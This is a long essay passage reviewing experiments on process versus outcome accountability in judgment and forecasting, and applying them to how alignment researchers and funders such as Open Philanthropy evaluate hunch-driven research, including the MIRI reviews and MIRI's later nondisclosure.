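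For a long time, most laboratory comparisons favored process accountability over outcome accountability. In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people who expected to explain how they made their probability judgments were better calibrated than people who expected a score for accuracy. (A person is well calibrated if the things she calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.) They suggested that a demand for results creates stress and gives no guidance, but another team later measured stress and found about the same amount under both kinds of accountability. In the 1996 study, having to explain also made people more likely to use irrelevant information.

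De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, asked whether the benefit depends on the task. In three studies, subjects learned to predict a number from several cues. In one version, they predicted the popularity of phones for elderly people from features such as color and shape. After each guess, subjects saw the right answer.

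In what the researchers called an elemental task, each feature raises or lowers a phone's popularity by a fixed amount. A subject who works out that blue is worth two points and a curved case is worth one can add them up. In a configural task, popularity isn't a simple sum of the features' values, so a feature that helps one phone may hurt another. Working out a value for each feature doesn't help much, and it is better to remember similar phones and how popular they were.

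Process accountability produced better judgments than outcome accountability in elemental tasks but not in configural ones. De Langhe and colleagues concluded that having to explain helps people find and apply rules but does not change how they judge from remembered cases. Research taste probably draws on both rules and remembered cases. A researcher may have a rule that results from a single random seed are unreliable, and a feeling that a new graph resembles several earlier ones that turned out to be wrong. On this evidence, asking her to explain her judgment would help her use the rule but would not improve the feeling.

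A replication found weaker evidence. Sluga (2021), in *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation from Erasmus University Rotterdam, repeated the elemental phone task with nearly the same materials, after consulting one of the original researchers. Subjects under process accountability learned that they would have to justify how they could tell a phone's popularity, and that only the quality of their argument would count. They predicted slightly better than subjects under outcome accountability, but the difference was about half the size of the original one, and so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. They also spent less than half a second longer on each prediction. Sluga found no sign of the improvement in calibration that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had reported.

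Sluga adds that there are almost no independent replications comparing the two kinds of accountability. In one of the few others, researchers failed to reproduce an early finding that people held accountable for process waste less on a failing project than people held accountable for outcomes.

If Jan Kulveit is right that experts judge worse when they have to justify themselves, the effect should appear in experiments with configural tasks. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) tested this with 144 people, who learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The features combined by multiplication, which favors relying on memory of past cases. For 20 of the 250 practice bugs, chosen at random, one group had to explain their estimate so that another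 person could reproduce it. They could win a voucher if the explanation worked.

On a scale from 0 to 50, this group's typical error on new bugs was 6.2, compared with 5.5 for people who explained nothing. Chance could easily produce a gap this size, and the data were five to six times as likely if the conditions made no difference as if they did. The group did not switch to rules either. About half still judged from remembered bugs, and they were more accurate than those who used rules. In a second experiment, with 110 people and an elemental task, Hoffmann and colleagues again found no benefit from justification. Its only clear effect was to make people less confident in the estimates they had just explained.

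This is evidence, though not decisive, against the claim that having to give reasons damages intuitive judgment. The subjects had only an hour or two of practice, whereas a Go master has decades, and they explained each estimate after making it. Other experiments have found harm. In one, people who were videotaped while sorting objects into categories learned more slowly when no simple rule fitted the categories. In another, people who had to account for their process solved fewer remote-associates problems, which involve finding one word that links several others. The answer to such a problem often comes suddenly. That study compared them with people who were not accountable to anyone, so outcome accountability might have done the same harm.

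Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, suspected that laboratory experiments had favored process accountability for a different reason. Experimenters usually told subjects that they would have to explain their process but not what a good process was. Subjects therefore didn't know their audience's standards, and this uncertainty produces self-criticism. Organizations tend to have known standards, which employees can satisfy by imitating them. Subjects in the process groups had also usually expected an interview about their thinking, while many in the outcome groups got only a payment for accuracy. Those in the process groups may have worked harder because somebody seemed interested in them.

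Patil and colleagues point out that a few words can change how a request sounds. An experimenter can require people to defend their views, or ask them to help her understand why they hold them. Researchers had not yet worked out how much such wording affects judgment.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Laboratory sessions also give people little time to learn from their results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of accountability over ten months, from August 2014 to June 2015, in the fourth year of a forecasting competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In that period, 1,850 people gave probabilities on as many as 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June, or whether the World Health Organization would report a case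 of Ebola in the European Union. Forecasters could write explanations and change their probabilities at any time before a question closed.

Every forecaster began with a 90-minute online course in guidelines called CHAMPS KNOW. The CHAMPS part covered reasoning. Forecasters learned to start from how often similar events had happened, look for information, adjust for news and the passage of time, use statistical models, review past mistakes, and spend effort where it was likely to help. The KNOW part covered politics, including what powerful people want, how institutions' rules constrain events, how pressure builds from below, and how much is unpredictable. Earlier versions of the course had improved accuracy.

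Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned forecasters to one of three kinds of accountability. About a third of them worked alone, and the rest worked in teams.

- Outcome accountability: forecasters could use the guidelines or ignore them, and only their accuracy counted. They received a score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month.
- Process accountability: only the quality of their process counted. They received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often, linking to sources and clicking on news stories. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, about 11 for each explanation, who rated how useful it was and how well it applied the guidelines. The raters didn't see the writer's name or probability.
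- Hybrid accountability: accuracy and process each counted for half.

A fourth group, on a separate platform, answered to nobody.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible answer to a question, they took the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), squared it, and added up the results. On a question with two possible answers, someone who gave 75 percent to the right one scored (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125, and someone who gave 50 percent to each scored 0.5. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible score is 2.

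To compare conditions, the researchers averaged the forecasts of everyone in each condition and scored that average on 135 questions. The right-hand column below converts each score into a probability that would earn it on a question with two answers.

| Condition | Brier score of the averaged forecast | Same score as always giving the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% |
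| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| No accountability | 0.411 | 55% |

Outcome accountability beat process accountability by 0.23 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small effect, and the hybrid beat it by 0.15. The gap between outcome accountability and no accountability was larger, at 0.49, but it is harder to interpret because the researchers report that they did not assign the no-accountability group at random and that its members received no training or feedback. The missing training probably mattered little, since another outcome-accountable group without the full course scored 0.269, about the same as the trained one. The missing feedback may have mattered more.

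Averaging many forecasts cancels out individual errors, so the researchers also scored each forecaster separately. Forecasters in the process group were slightly less accurate than those in the outcome group on the Brier score, and about equally accurate on a second measure. Those in the hybrid group did as well as those in the outcome group.

The gap between the outcome and process groups widened over the life of each question and, somewhat less reliably, over the season. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones. Chang and colleagues had predicted this because they thought guidelines protect people from obvious mistakes at first, while people who answer only for results are freer to experiment and find out what works.

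The process group was the least accurate of the three, which is odd because it had the strongest incentive to use the guidelines, and in every condition forecasters who reported using them more were more accurate. One possible explanation is that good forecasters in earlier years updated often because they were following the news closely, whereas someone who updates often to raise her score may have learned nothing new. The researchers hid the exact scoring formula from forecasters, which should have limited such updating but may not have prevented it.

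The process group did better at explaining. Raters changed their own forecasts 10.6 percent of the time after reading one of its explanations, compared with 9.9 percent for the hybrid group's and 8.2 percent for the outcome group's. Across all conditions, 85 percent of these changes were improvements, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. If that 85 percent applies equally to each group, a thousand readings of process explanations would lead to about 90 better forecasts and 16 worse ones, compared with about 70 and 12 for outcome explanations.

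People who had to explain themselves helped more readers because they persuaded more readers. To a reader who accepted them, their explanations were no more valuable than other people's. Chang and colleagues suspect that people often misjudge how much they learn from each other's explanations.

The researchers are also cautious about the main result. They tested only one design for each kind of accountability, so a skeptic could say they chose a weak form of process accountability, with the wrong guidelines or feedback that came too slowly. They think detailed personal feedback on each guideline might have helped the process group. Dropouts could also have affected the comparison. Among people who worked alone, 86 percent of the outcome group stayed to the end, compared with 78 percent of the process group. If good forecasters were more likely to resent the monthly scores and leave, the process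 condition would look worse than it was.

The tournament also suited outcome accountability unusually well, because forecasters faced more than 130 questions with definite answers and soon learned how they had done. The researchers consider their results most relevant to forecasts 12 to 24 months ahead, and leave open whether outcome accountability would work as well with less feedback.

### From experiments to alignment forums

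None of these experiments involved alignment researchers, so applying their results to alignment forums is an inference. Its strength depends on how closely conditions on a forum resemble those in the experiments.

A regular writer on the AI Alignment Forum knows that most of her readers believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and their comments and votes on earlier posts have taught her which arguments they like. On the question of catastrophe, she resembles the subjects who expected a liberal or a conservative partner. The 1989 results suggest that she will drift toward her readers' view by thinking through their reasons as she prepares her post, and she may not notice that she has conformed.

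Her readers disagree sharply about interpretability, though. If she writes about it, no position will please all of them, so her situation is closer to that of the subjects who expected a stranger. The explicit-reasoning norm should therefore produce more self-criticism about questions the field disputes than about premises nearly everyone in it accepts. This is unfortunate, because a mistake in a shared premise would affect more people's work.

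Forum readers also tend to ask a researcher why she believes in her agenda only after she has published it under her name and perhaps spent years on it. In the 1989 experiment, people became defensive after marking a few scales minutes earlier. The researcher is probably much more committed than they were, so she will mostly give reasons why she was right.

Readers can still learn from a defensive answer by checking its claims and finding the weak step, as commenters did with Wei Dai's argument about hidden problems. But the exchange is unlikely to make the writer more open-minded, and her failure to change her mind in public isn't strong evidence that she can't do so in private.

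The norm may do more good before anyone posts. Someone choosing her first project who knows that readers with conflicting views will ask her to justify it meets most of the conditions in Lerner and Tetlock's review. This describes newcomers better than established researchers, who already have positions to defend. MATS asks its participants for a written research plan that includes their reasons for choosing the project, but a participant who knows which agenda her mentor favors can easily please him by favoring it too. The mentor could withhold his opinion until she has handed in the plan.

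Fixed standards are another risk. Experienced forum writers know that readers like explicit probabilities, named cruxes and a list of ways the project could fail. These are good habits, but the tournament also rewarded good habits, and forecasters rewarded for them were less accurate than those rewarded for accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because forum readers respond to what a post says and don't just count its links, so they can penalize a post for a meaningless probability if they notice it.

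Outcome accountability can't serve as a replacement, at least for the largest choices, because a researcher may choose only about ten agendas in a career, and ten outcomes would reveal little. In the tournament, the difference between the outcome and process groups was 3.6 times its standard error over 135 questions. The same average difference over ten questions would be only about 1.0 times its standard error, below the roughly 2.3 times needed to pass the usual test of significance. Those figures come from the pooled forecasts of hundreds of people, so one person's ten choices would be even harder to tell from luck.

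A forum that rewards good explanations also has to consider whether they persuade readers of the right things. Encouraging better explanations was safe in the tournament because 85 percent of the changes they caused were improvements. Nobody knows the figure for posts about alignment. If most of the changes those posts caused were for the worse, clearer and more persuasive posts would do more harm than vague ones.

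The experiments also don't address one of the main complaints against the norm, which is that a grantmaker who funds only applicants who explain themselves well could turn away people with excellent judgment. The experiments scored everyone's judgments and excluded nobody for explaining badly, so they didn't measure how many such people would be turned away. They did test whether having to explain makes a person's judgment worse, and so far it has done so slightly or not at all in most of the tasks described here.

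The hybrid condition, in which forecasters answered for both accuracy and process, is probably the best model for a field with few outcomes to score. Individually, these forecasters were as accurate as people who answered only for accuracy, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as those of people who answered only for process. Alignment researchers can't score research agendas for accuracy, but they can score smaller predictions whose outcomes will be known within months.

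The researcher with the small networks could post a probability and a paragraph of reasons before each of her next 20 experiments, when she had no result to defend. If her reason was a hunch, she could say so and lose some credit for the explanation, but she would still earn credit for accuracy if the hunch was good. Twenty predictions would give readers only a rough idea of her skill. Readers would learn more if other researchers forecast the same experiments, because they could then tell whether she was a good forecaster or had picked easy questions.

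## How exploratory alignment research fares when funders ask for reasons

The experiments on accountability kept every participant, however badly they explained themselves. A funder who asks for reasons turns people away, and some of them will have good judgment. Suppose that 200 people apply for grants and 40 of them have good judgment about what to study. Of those 40, 60 percent can explain their plans well, and so can 25 percent of the other 160. (All of these numbers are invented.)

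| Group | Good judgment | Others | Share with good judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Funded for explaining well | 24 | 40 | 38% |
| Turned away | 16 | 120 | 12% |
| Funded, after half of the others learn to explain well | 24 | 80 | 23% |
| Turned away, after the same change | 16 | 80 | 17% |

Asking for reasons nearly doubles the share of grants that go to people with good judgment. As in the earlier example with 100 applicants, the gain depends on how much more often people with good judgment explain themselves well. Here they do so 2.4 times as often as the others, which raises the odds that a grantee has good judgment from 0.25 (40 to 160) to 0.6 (24 to 40). If the share of the others who write good explanations rises to half, the ratio drops to 1.2 and most of the gain disappears.

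Funders publish what they look for, so applicants can find out what to write. An exception like the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's, which allows a vaguer case, could let this funder accept some of the 16 good applicants it turns away, but it would also allow unsupported hunches.

Real funders can count how many applicants explain themselves well, but not how many have good judgment. They also don't know how quickly weak applicants learn to imitate strong ones, how many good researchers never apply, or whether the work of the 16 they lose would have been as valuable as that of the 24 they keep. Defenders of hunch-driven research think it would have been more valuable.

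### Problems that nobody can state yet

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made this case in 2025, in advice to people who want to work on the hard parts of alignment. His argument has three premises:

1. The central problems concern what minds, values and concepts are, and nobody can yet state them precisely.
2. Funders, mentors and collaborators support work whose value they can see.
3. People who study the central problems therefore get less money, guidance and company than people who study easier ones.

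Wei Dai's problems are hidden mainly from executives and officials, but even specialists struggle to put Benson-Tilsen's into words. Benson-Tilsen thinks a researcher who discusses only tidy empirical or mathematical questions will miss them. Coefficient Giving admitted that its 2025 list of research areas favored what its evaluators already knew, which gives his second premise some support.

If he is right, a disproportionate number of the 16 people with good judgment whom the funder in the example rejects study central problems. Suppose that 10 of the 40 applicants with good judgment study central problems and only 30 percent of them can explain their plans well, compared with 70 percent of the other 30. The funder still supports 24 people with good judgment, but only three of them study central problems. That is about 12 percent, compared with 25 percent of the applicants with good judgment.

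The best reply to this argument is that it doesn't help a funder choose. Most ideas that are hard to state may be merely confused, even if most central problems are hard to state. Benson-Tilsen would agree with much of this. He warns newcomers against asking "what even is alignment?" just because it is the easiest assumption to question. He wants them to invent proposals and find out why those proposals can't work, five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He also tells them to notice when they hope an idea is good because it might bring them funding. This is more self-criticism than most funders ask for, but the researcher does it alone, so a funder can't easily tell whether she has done it.

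A reader who was excited by this advice pointed out that a newcomer's ability to do such research is also hard to judge, perhaps even for the newcomer. Newcomers might have to spend years on more conventional projects to prove themselves, which would put off talented people from other fields. Benson-Tilsen called this a big problem and had no clear answer. He had suggested to about ten people that they take a job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch, but he guessed that most people who try this adopt their workplace's opinions instead. One alternative is to pay newcomers to explore for a few years.

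In the same discussion, he said he doesn't think most current alignment research moves toward aligning a very capable system, but he thinks some of it makes the risks plain to other people. He conceded that good work of this kind is arguably worth more at the margin than attempts to solve alignment, because it may slow AI development. A funder could therefore accept all three of his premises and still spend the next dollar on research that is easy to explain.

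### Searching where the light is

A field can neglect hard problems even if no funder asks for written reasons. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) begins with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks most of the field is similarly working on easier problems and neglecting the hard ones.

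He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months studying how to get an AI system to report what it knows, even when its overseers can't check. She learns why this is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI policy. Bob spends a few months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces some small results, feels that he is making progress, and keeps his funding. It is easy to see that Bob has produced something, but hard to measure whether he has made humanity safer.

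When this happens across a field, it can quickly change the field's makeup, even if everyone reasons well and writes honest proposals. Suppose that 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, 10 percent of the people on hard problems and 70 percent of the people on easy ones have results to show, and everyone else leaves. After one year, five people remain on hard problems and 35 on easy ones. After two years, only about one in 50 of those who remain is working on a hard problem.

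Wentworth's conclusion needs three premises: that easy problems produce visible results sooner, that researchers and funders stay with work that produces such results, and that the easy problems aren't the ones survival depends on. He explains the first two but mostly assumes the third. He sends critics elsewhere to argue about it, because answering every researcher's defense of their own work would take hundreds of pages. He also concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones under his selection model. The model therefore shows that a research area's popularity is poor evidence of its value, but not that popular research is worthless.

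Researchers who work incrementally can answer that science usually advances by small steps that somebody can check. One newcomer wrote on LessWrong that advice to confront the hardest problem first had led him to do nothing, or something only loosely related to preventing a disaster. When he joined an alignment program, he saw researchers making small improvements to earlier work and learning from experiments, and he came to think this was a good way to work. Whether it is fast enough depends on how much time remains and how well lessons from present systems carry over to later ones. Researchers disagree about both.

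Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything. He describes a third newcomer, Carol, who reaches the hard core of a problem, sees nowhere to begin, and turns away within seconds. She thinks of a reason only afterward, such as that the easier version will make useful progress or that future AI systems can solve the rest. If someone refutes her reason, she will find another. Wentworth is accusing people of rationalizing, even though they may explain themselves very well. But someone who stays with a hard problem may also be avoiding something, because it is comfortable to have no results when nobody expects any. Wentworth says he is speculating about what other researchers are thinking.

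In another of his examples, the head of an AI company wants to win the race to build advanced AI and consults two intelligent safety researchers. One thinks alignment is incompatible with racing. The other has a view that, on a generous reading, might permit it, and the company adopts a version of that view. Both advisers could have given honest and careful reasons, so an outsider who relied on the stated reasons for the adopted view would miss the bias, which was in the choice of adviser.

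Wentworth would avoid all this by recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and having them form a community mostly separate from the present field. In his experience, such people see ways to make progress where others see none. The separation would protect them from fashions, but it would also leave them to judge one another's ideas, and a small group of able people can share a mistake for a long time.

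*Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* proposes asking whether a line of research is likely to lead to better ones, as well as whether it is making progress now. Funders could put that question to such a group. The post describes a conversation where Wentworth guessed that his own approach was perhaps three paradigms away from the right one. A researcher could defend work like that without claiming it will solve anything directly. However, the post acknowledges that people may not be able to answer the question accurately, and researchers in a failing program can always promise that its successor will do better.

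Two of the comments are more useful to a grantmaker. One commenter separates how a scientist should choose her ideas from how outsiders should judge them. She should usually ask whether she is getting closer to understanding what is happening. Outsiders will look at whether she has solved a problem they recognize, so she should occasionally ask how likely she is to do that. Another commenter suggests asking whether a line of work is valuable only if its assumptions are right, or whether much of its value lies in discovering where they are wrong. The researcher with the small networks could answer that question about her next experiment even if she can't say why she chose it.

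### Shelter for early ideas

A hunch may also be too new to defend. In *Butterfly Ideas*, Elizabeth Van Nostrand describes friends who test every idea until it breaks. She compares them to someone who is shown a butterfly as an example of flight, crushes it, and points to the body as proof that butterflies can't fly. She argues that few ideas start out strong enough for hard criticism and that some weak ones would become useful if they survived, so critics who attack too soon destroy good ideas along with bad ones. She recommends telling listeners that an idea is a butterfly, so that they can help develop it without implying that they agree with it or will act on it.

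Her main example is less clear-cut than her argument. A friend proposed a plan that would have required a lot from her. She began to argue, and the friend snapped at her to stop ruining their dreams. She stopped, and they talked at length about what the friend wanted and why this plan might achieve it. Within a week, all her objections had proved right and they dropped the plan. She had learned a lot about her friend, but she says that exploring the idea was demanding and worth it only because they were so close. With anyone else, she would have wished them luck and gone about her day.

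A grantmaker with a hundred applicants is in the same position as anyone else. The example also doesn't show an idea becoming good because it was protected from criticism, since the critic was right from the beginning. Still, a grantmaker has options between spending a week considering each idea sympathetically and requiring a full written case from every applicant. He could pay a fixed amount for three months of work on a hunch, ask for no justification, and say at the outset that a longer grant will need one.

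Van Nostrand almost never discusses such ideas in public, where people read inattentively and respond to a simplified version. She publishes only the "very defensible end" of what she thinks. If other writers do the same, someone who learns about alignment from public forums will see mainly ideas that were easy to defend, and may conclude that all of a good researcher's ideas are easy to defend.

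Curiosity needs some checking even when it deserves protection. In another LessWrong discussion, about whether researchers should follow curiosity instead of a theory of impact, one commenter cited the physicist Richard Feynman as a success. When Feynman was stuck and couldn't work on anything important, he recovered by playing with the mathematics of physical problems that merely interested him. The same commenter cited virology as a warning. In his view, virologists were curious about whatever they could study with the tools of molecular biology, and much less curious about how viruses travel through the air, which mattered in a pandemic.

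The commenter proposed that funders support harmless work out of curiosity alone, but require a theory of impact from anyone whose experiments could be dangerous. In alignment, that would include research likely to make AI systems more capable. The rule is sensible because it demands the most explanation where a mistake would hurt other people. But it would have been awkward for the field's oldest research nonprofit, which came to think that some of its most exploratory work shouldn't be published.

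### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy tried harder than almost any other funder has to find out whether MIRI's unusual research taste was good. MIRI was pursuing Agent Foundations, a mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would think and choose, which few people had the background to assess. According to Open Philanthropy's account of its grant, MIRI chose five recent papers or results that it considered among its best, and Open Philanthropy had them reviewed.

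Four of the five papers dealt with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that a reasoner could work out with enough computing time. Nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of π, so a sensible person would give it about a one in ten chance of being a seven. Under standard probability theory, the probability must be zero or one, because the digit is already fixed. The fifth dealt with how a computer program can trust proofs about programs like itself.

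Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, did the internal reviews of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student did the external reviews. MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep the fifth result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its research mattered, and the advisers and staff then met for a day.

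A program officer asked Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, to predict the reviews of three MIRI papers before they came in. Soares published his predictions with his replies to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). Open Philanthropy published the reviews in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

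| Paper | Soares's chance that an outside reviewer would call it good | What outside reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|
| A program that reasons about its own proofs | 10% | An important milestone, and about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately |
| Probabilities that respect logical relations | 20% | Not particularly interesting to one reviewer, and not extremely impressive to the other |
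| Learning patterns in the results of computations | 8% | Problems in the proofs, according to one reviewer, and very little added to existing knowledge, according to the other |

Soares was too pessimistic about the first paper but broadly right about the others. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer found several steps in a proof that didn't follow as written, but suspected that MIRI could repair them. In response, Soares agreed the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications.

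MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it was making progress, because there wouldn't be time for enough discussion. If so, lukewarm reviews are only weak evidence that it wasn't making progress. Suppose the chance of lukewarm reviews is 85 percent if MIRI is making real progress and 95 percent if it isn't. A funder who thought real progress was 50 percent likely should lower that estimate only to 47 percent after seeing lukewarm reviews. If real progress would have impressed reviewers half the time, and the 95 percent figure stayed the same, the estimate should fall to 34 percent. But a group with no good ideas would also have reason to give MIRI's warning, so the funder has to judge independently how easily outsiders can recognize progress.

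Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that methods that worked in a real AI system would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think "Oh I could have thought of that." On this view, technical difficulty is a poor measure of value in this field. However, reviewers react the same way to trivial ideas.

Soares could state much of the disagreement, and he guessed that most of it came from two beliefs. Compared with the advisers, he thought it would be much harder to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and easier for basic research to change which kind of advanced AI people build first. A critic can argue with both beliefs. But he couldn't convey why MIRI had picked these mathematical puzzles over others. That was a matter of mathematical intuition, he wrote, and "transferring the reasoning behind inchoate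 mathematical intuitions turns out to be really difficult." He hoped that outsiders could judge the intuitions more objectively as MIRI built up a record of solving its problems or failing to.

The reviewers relied on taste too. One adviser wrote that a result "just doesn't feel to my aesthetic" like a deep one that illuminates many others. The adviser also gave reasons, including that the result described what a reasoner would do eventually, while what matters is how a system behaves after thinking for a limited time. When asked how the paper might still turn out to matter, the adviser listed having misunderstood it and called this very possible. The adviser judged the paper somewhere between having no special claim to relevance and being less promising than other safety research. The two advisers who reviewed the paper on self-trusting proofs called it "fairly typical" and "less promising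 than usual".

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that Agent Foundations had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Its advisers thought the program especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They compared all the work they had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this sounded harsher than it was, and said he would be ecstatic if he told a bright student to work on AI safety, left them alone and got back what MIRI had produced.

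Open Philanthropy's review did not settle the main question. Open Philanthropy said it wasn't confident it fully understood MIRI's research, and it published its conclusions about relevance without the detailed reasoning, which it planned to write up later. A small team could reasonably have trouble fully explaining in writing why it believes in a research program, given that a funder with twelve reviewers couldn't fully explain its doubts in writing.

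### From $500,000 to $3.75 million

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of what MIRI expected to spend that year. MIRI (2016) described the grant as its largest so far. Open Philanthropy had decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers.

The grantmakers gave MIRI money mostly because of uncertainty and MIRI's past. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when almost nobody else did, and as early as 2001 it had described in detail the problem of giving AI systems the right values. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects longer than the other advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's research. The grantmakers valued having some researchers whose approach differed from everyone else's. They also wanted to compensate MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.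 They wrote that they could have justified any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year and chose one that would accurately signal their attitude.

Open Philanthropy said that it would probably reassess MIRI in two years, and would then need to see a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for its research, impressive results from a newer machine learning program, or some other new benefit. Before the two years were up, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount.

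Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the increase. It had made more grants in the area by then, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement. And a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them over time. The researcher was interested in AI safety, and the machine learning community regarded them as outstanding. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had found nobody with similar credentials who was as enthusiastic.

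The case is a poor argument against explaining research, though it shows how far a first set of reviewers can differ from a later one. MIRI's supporters could say that its taste was good all along and that the funder needed a year to find someone able to see it. But in 2016 MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and had asked to keep the result confidential. Once the work was public, MIRI's best evidence could reach someone who hadn't already spent years talking to MIRI.

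It also doesn't show that the later reviewer was right. Given the balance of its advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy was still skeptical that MIRI's research was valuable. It had become more confident only in the weaker claim that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One well-chosen person had persuaded the funder to grant a large sum by vouching for technical work, though it still couldn't explain how that work would make AI safer.

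Open Philanthropy calls its general approach to such bets hits-based giving. It expects many grants to fail and hopes that a few large successes will make up for them. For example, a $3.75 million grant with a 5 percent chance of achieving something worth $100 million has an expected value of $5 million, so it is a good bet even though it will almost certainly fail. Open Philanthropy also defends making some grants that nobody can fully justify in writing, because a funder who waits for a complete justification will miss projects that few people yet understand.

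If the chance is 2 percent, the same grant is worth only $2 million, and nobody can tell from reading a proposal whether its chance is 2 percent or 5 percent. Any applicant can claim a small chance of an enormous benefit, so a funder who gives up on written justification needs another way to tell projects apart. In 2017, Open Philanthropy used the opinion of an expert with no obvious stake in MIRI.

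Among the 200 invented applicants, 12 percent of those the funder turned away had good judgment, compared with 38 percent of those it funded. Assuming that grants to people without good judgment achieve nothing, a grant to a randomly chosen reject is worth as much as a grant to a successful applicant only if the good researchers among the rejects would achieve about 3.2 times as much as the good researchers who were funded. That might be true if Benson-Tilsen is right about who gets turned away. Once half of the weak applicants have learned to write well, the figures are 17 and 23 percent, and the good researchers among the rejects need to achieve only about 1.4 times as much. Funders therefore have more reason to award some grants without a test when the test is easier to imitate.

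### MIRI stops publishing by default

MIRI soon gave outsiders much less to review. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described research directions that MIRI had begun the year before and said that MIRI would not release their technical details any time soon. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that nondisclosure had become the default for its research overall.

In the new work, MIRI looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks by making many small adjustments. It hoped to find equally general foundations that people could understand and align from the start. Such foundations might also help somebody build a dangerous system, which would be a reason to keep them secret. MIRI was already cautious by habit. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that it had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing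 the work.

Soares defended MIRI's research as "deconfusion", his term for becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. At ten, he was confused about infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been. By 20 he wasn't, because he could learn the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He thought people were still similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal. He admitted that outsiders would have to judge MIRI's progress mainly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to back them up.

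He also argued that scientists have often had mostly correct intuitions long before anyone could state them. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena through intuitions he could express only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and put those intuitions into three lines of mathematics.

The example of Faraday and Maxwell supports funding a researcher who can't yet explain her reasoning, but it counts against secrecy, because Maxwell could formalize Faraday's intuition only after reading about it. Soares himself says that these fields began to build quickly once researchers could pass the ideas on accurately. The example also leaves out scientists whose equally strong intuitions led nowhere, whom historians have less reason to remember.

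Soares wrote that the research kept opening up exciting new questions, that nobody at MIRI expected it to die out soon, and that some there hoped it might eventually address every basic problem in alignment. A year later, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointment with the concrete results. Then, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI stopped partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

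The people who knew the work best, and probably had the best taste for it, had been too optimistic. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition would predict this, since nobody at MIRI had repeated practice at replacing the foundations of machine learning. But a single failure is weak evidence that the decision to try was wrong. A funder who makes hits-based grants expects most of them to fail, and MIRI might have been right to take a gamble with a 5 percent chance of success.

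The failure of the later research only partly vindicates the reviewers of 2016, because they had doubted a different program, Agent Foundations. But Soares had told readers that if they weren't excited by logical induction and related work, they probably wouldn't be excited by the new directions either. Most of the reviewers weren't excited by that work, so by his account they would probably have been skeptical of the research that failed.

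MIRI also deserves credit for how it ended the project. Published criticism of the technical work didn't force the decision, because outsiders had almost nothing to criticize. MIRI's leaders had put their reputations and years of effort into the project, but they gave it up after about four years and said so publicly. Secrecy didn't prevent them from noticing that they were failing, though it is impossible to say whether outside critics would have helped them notice in two years instead of four.

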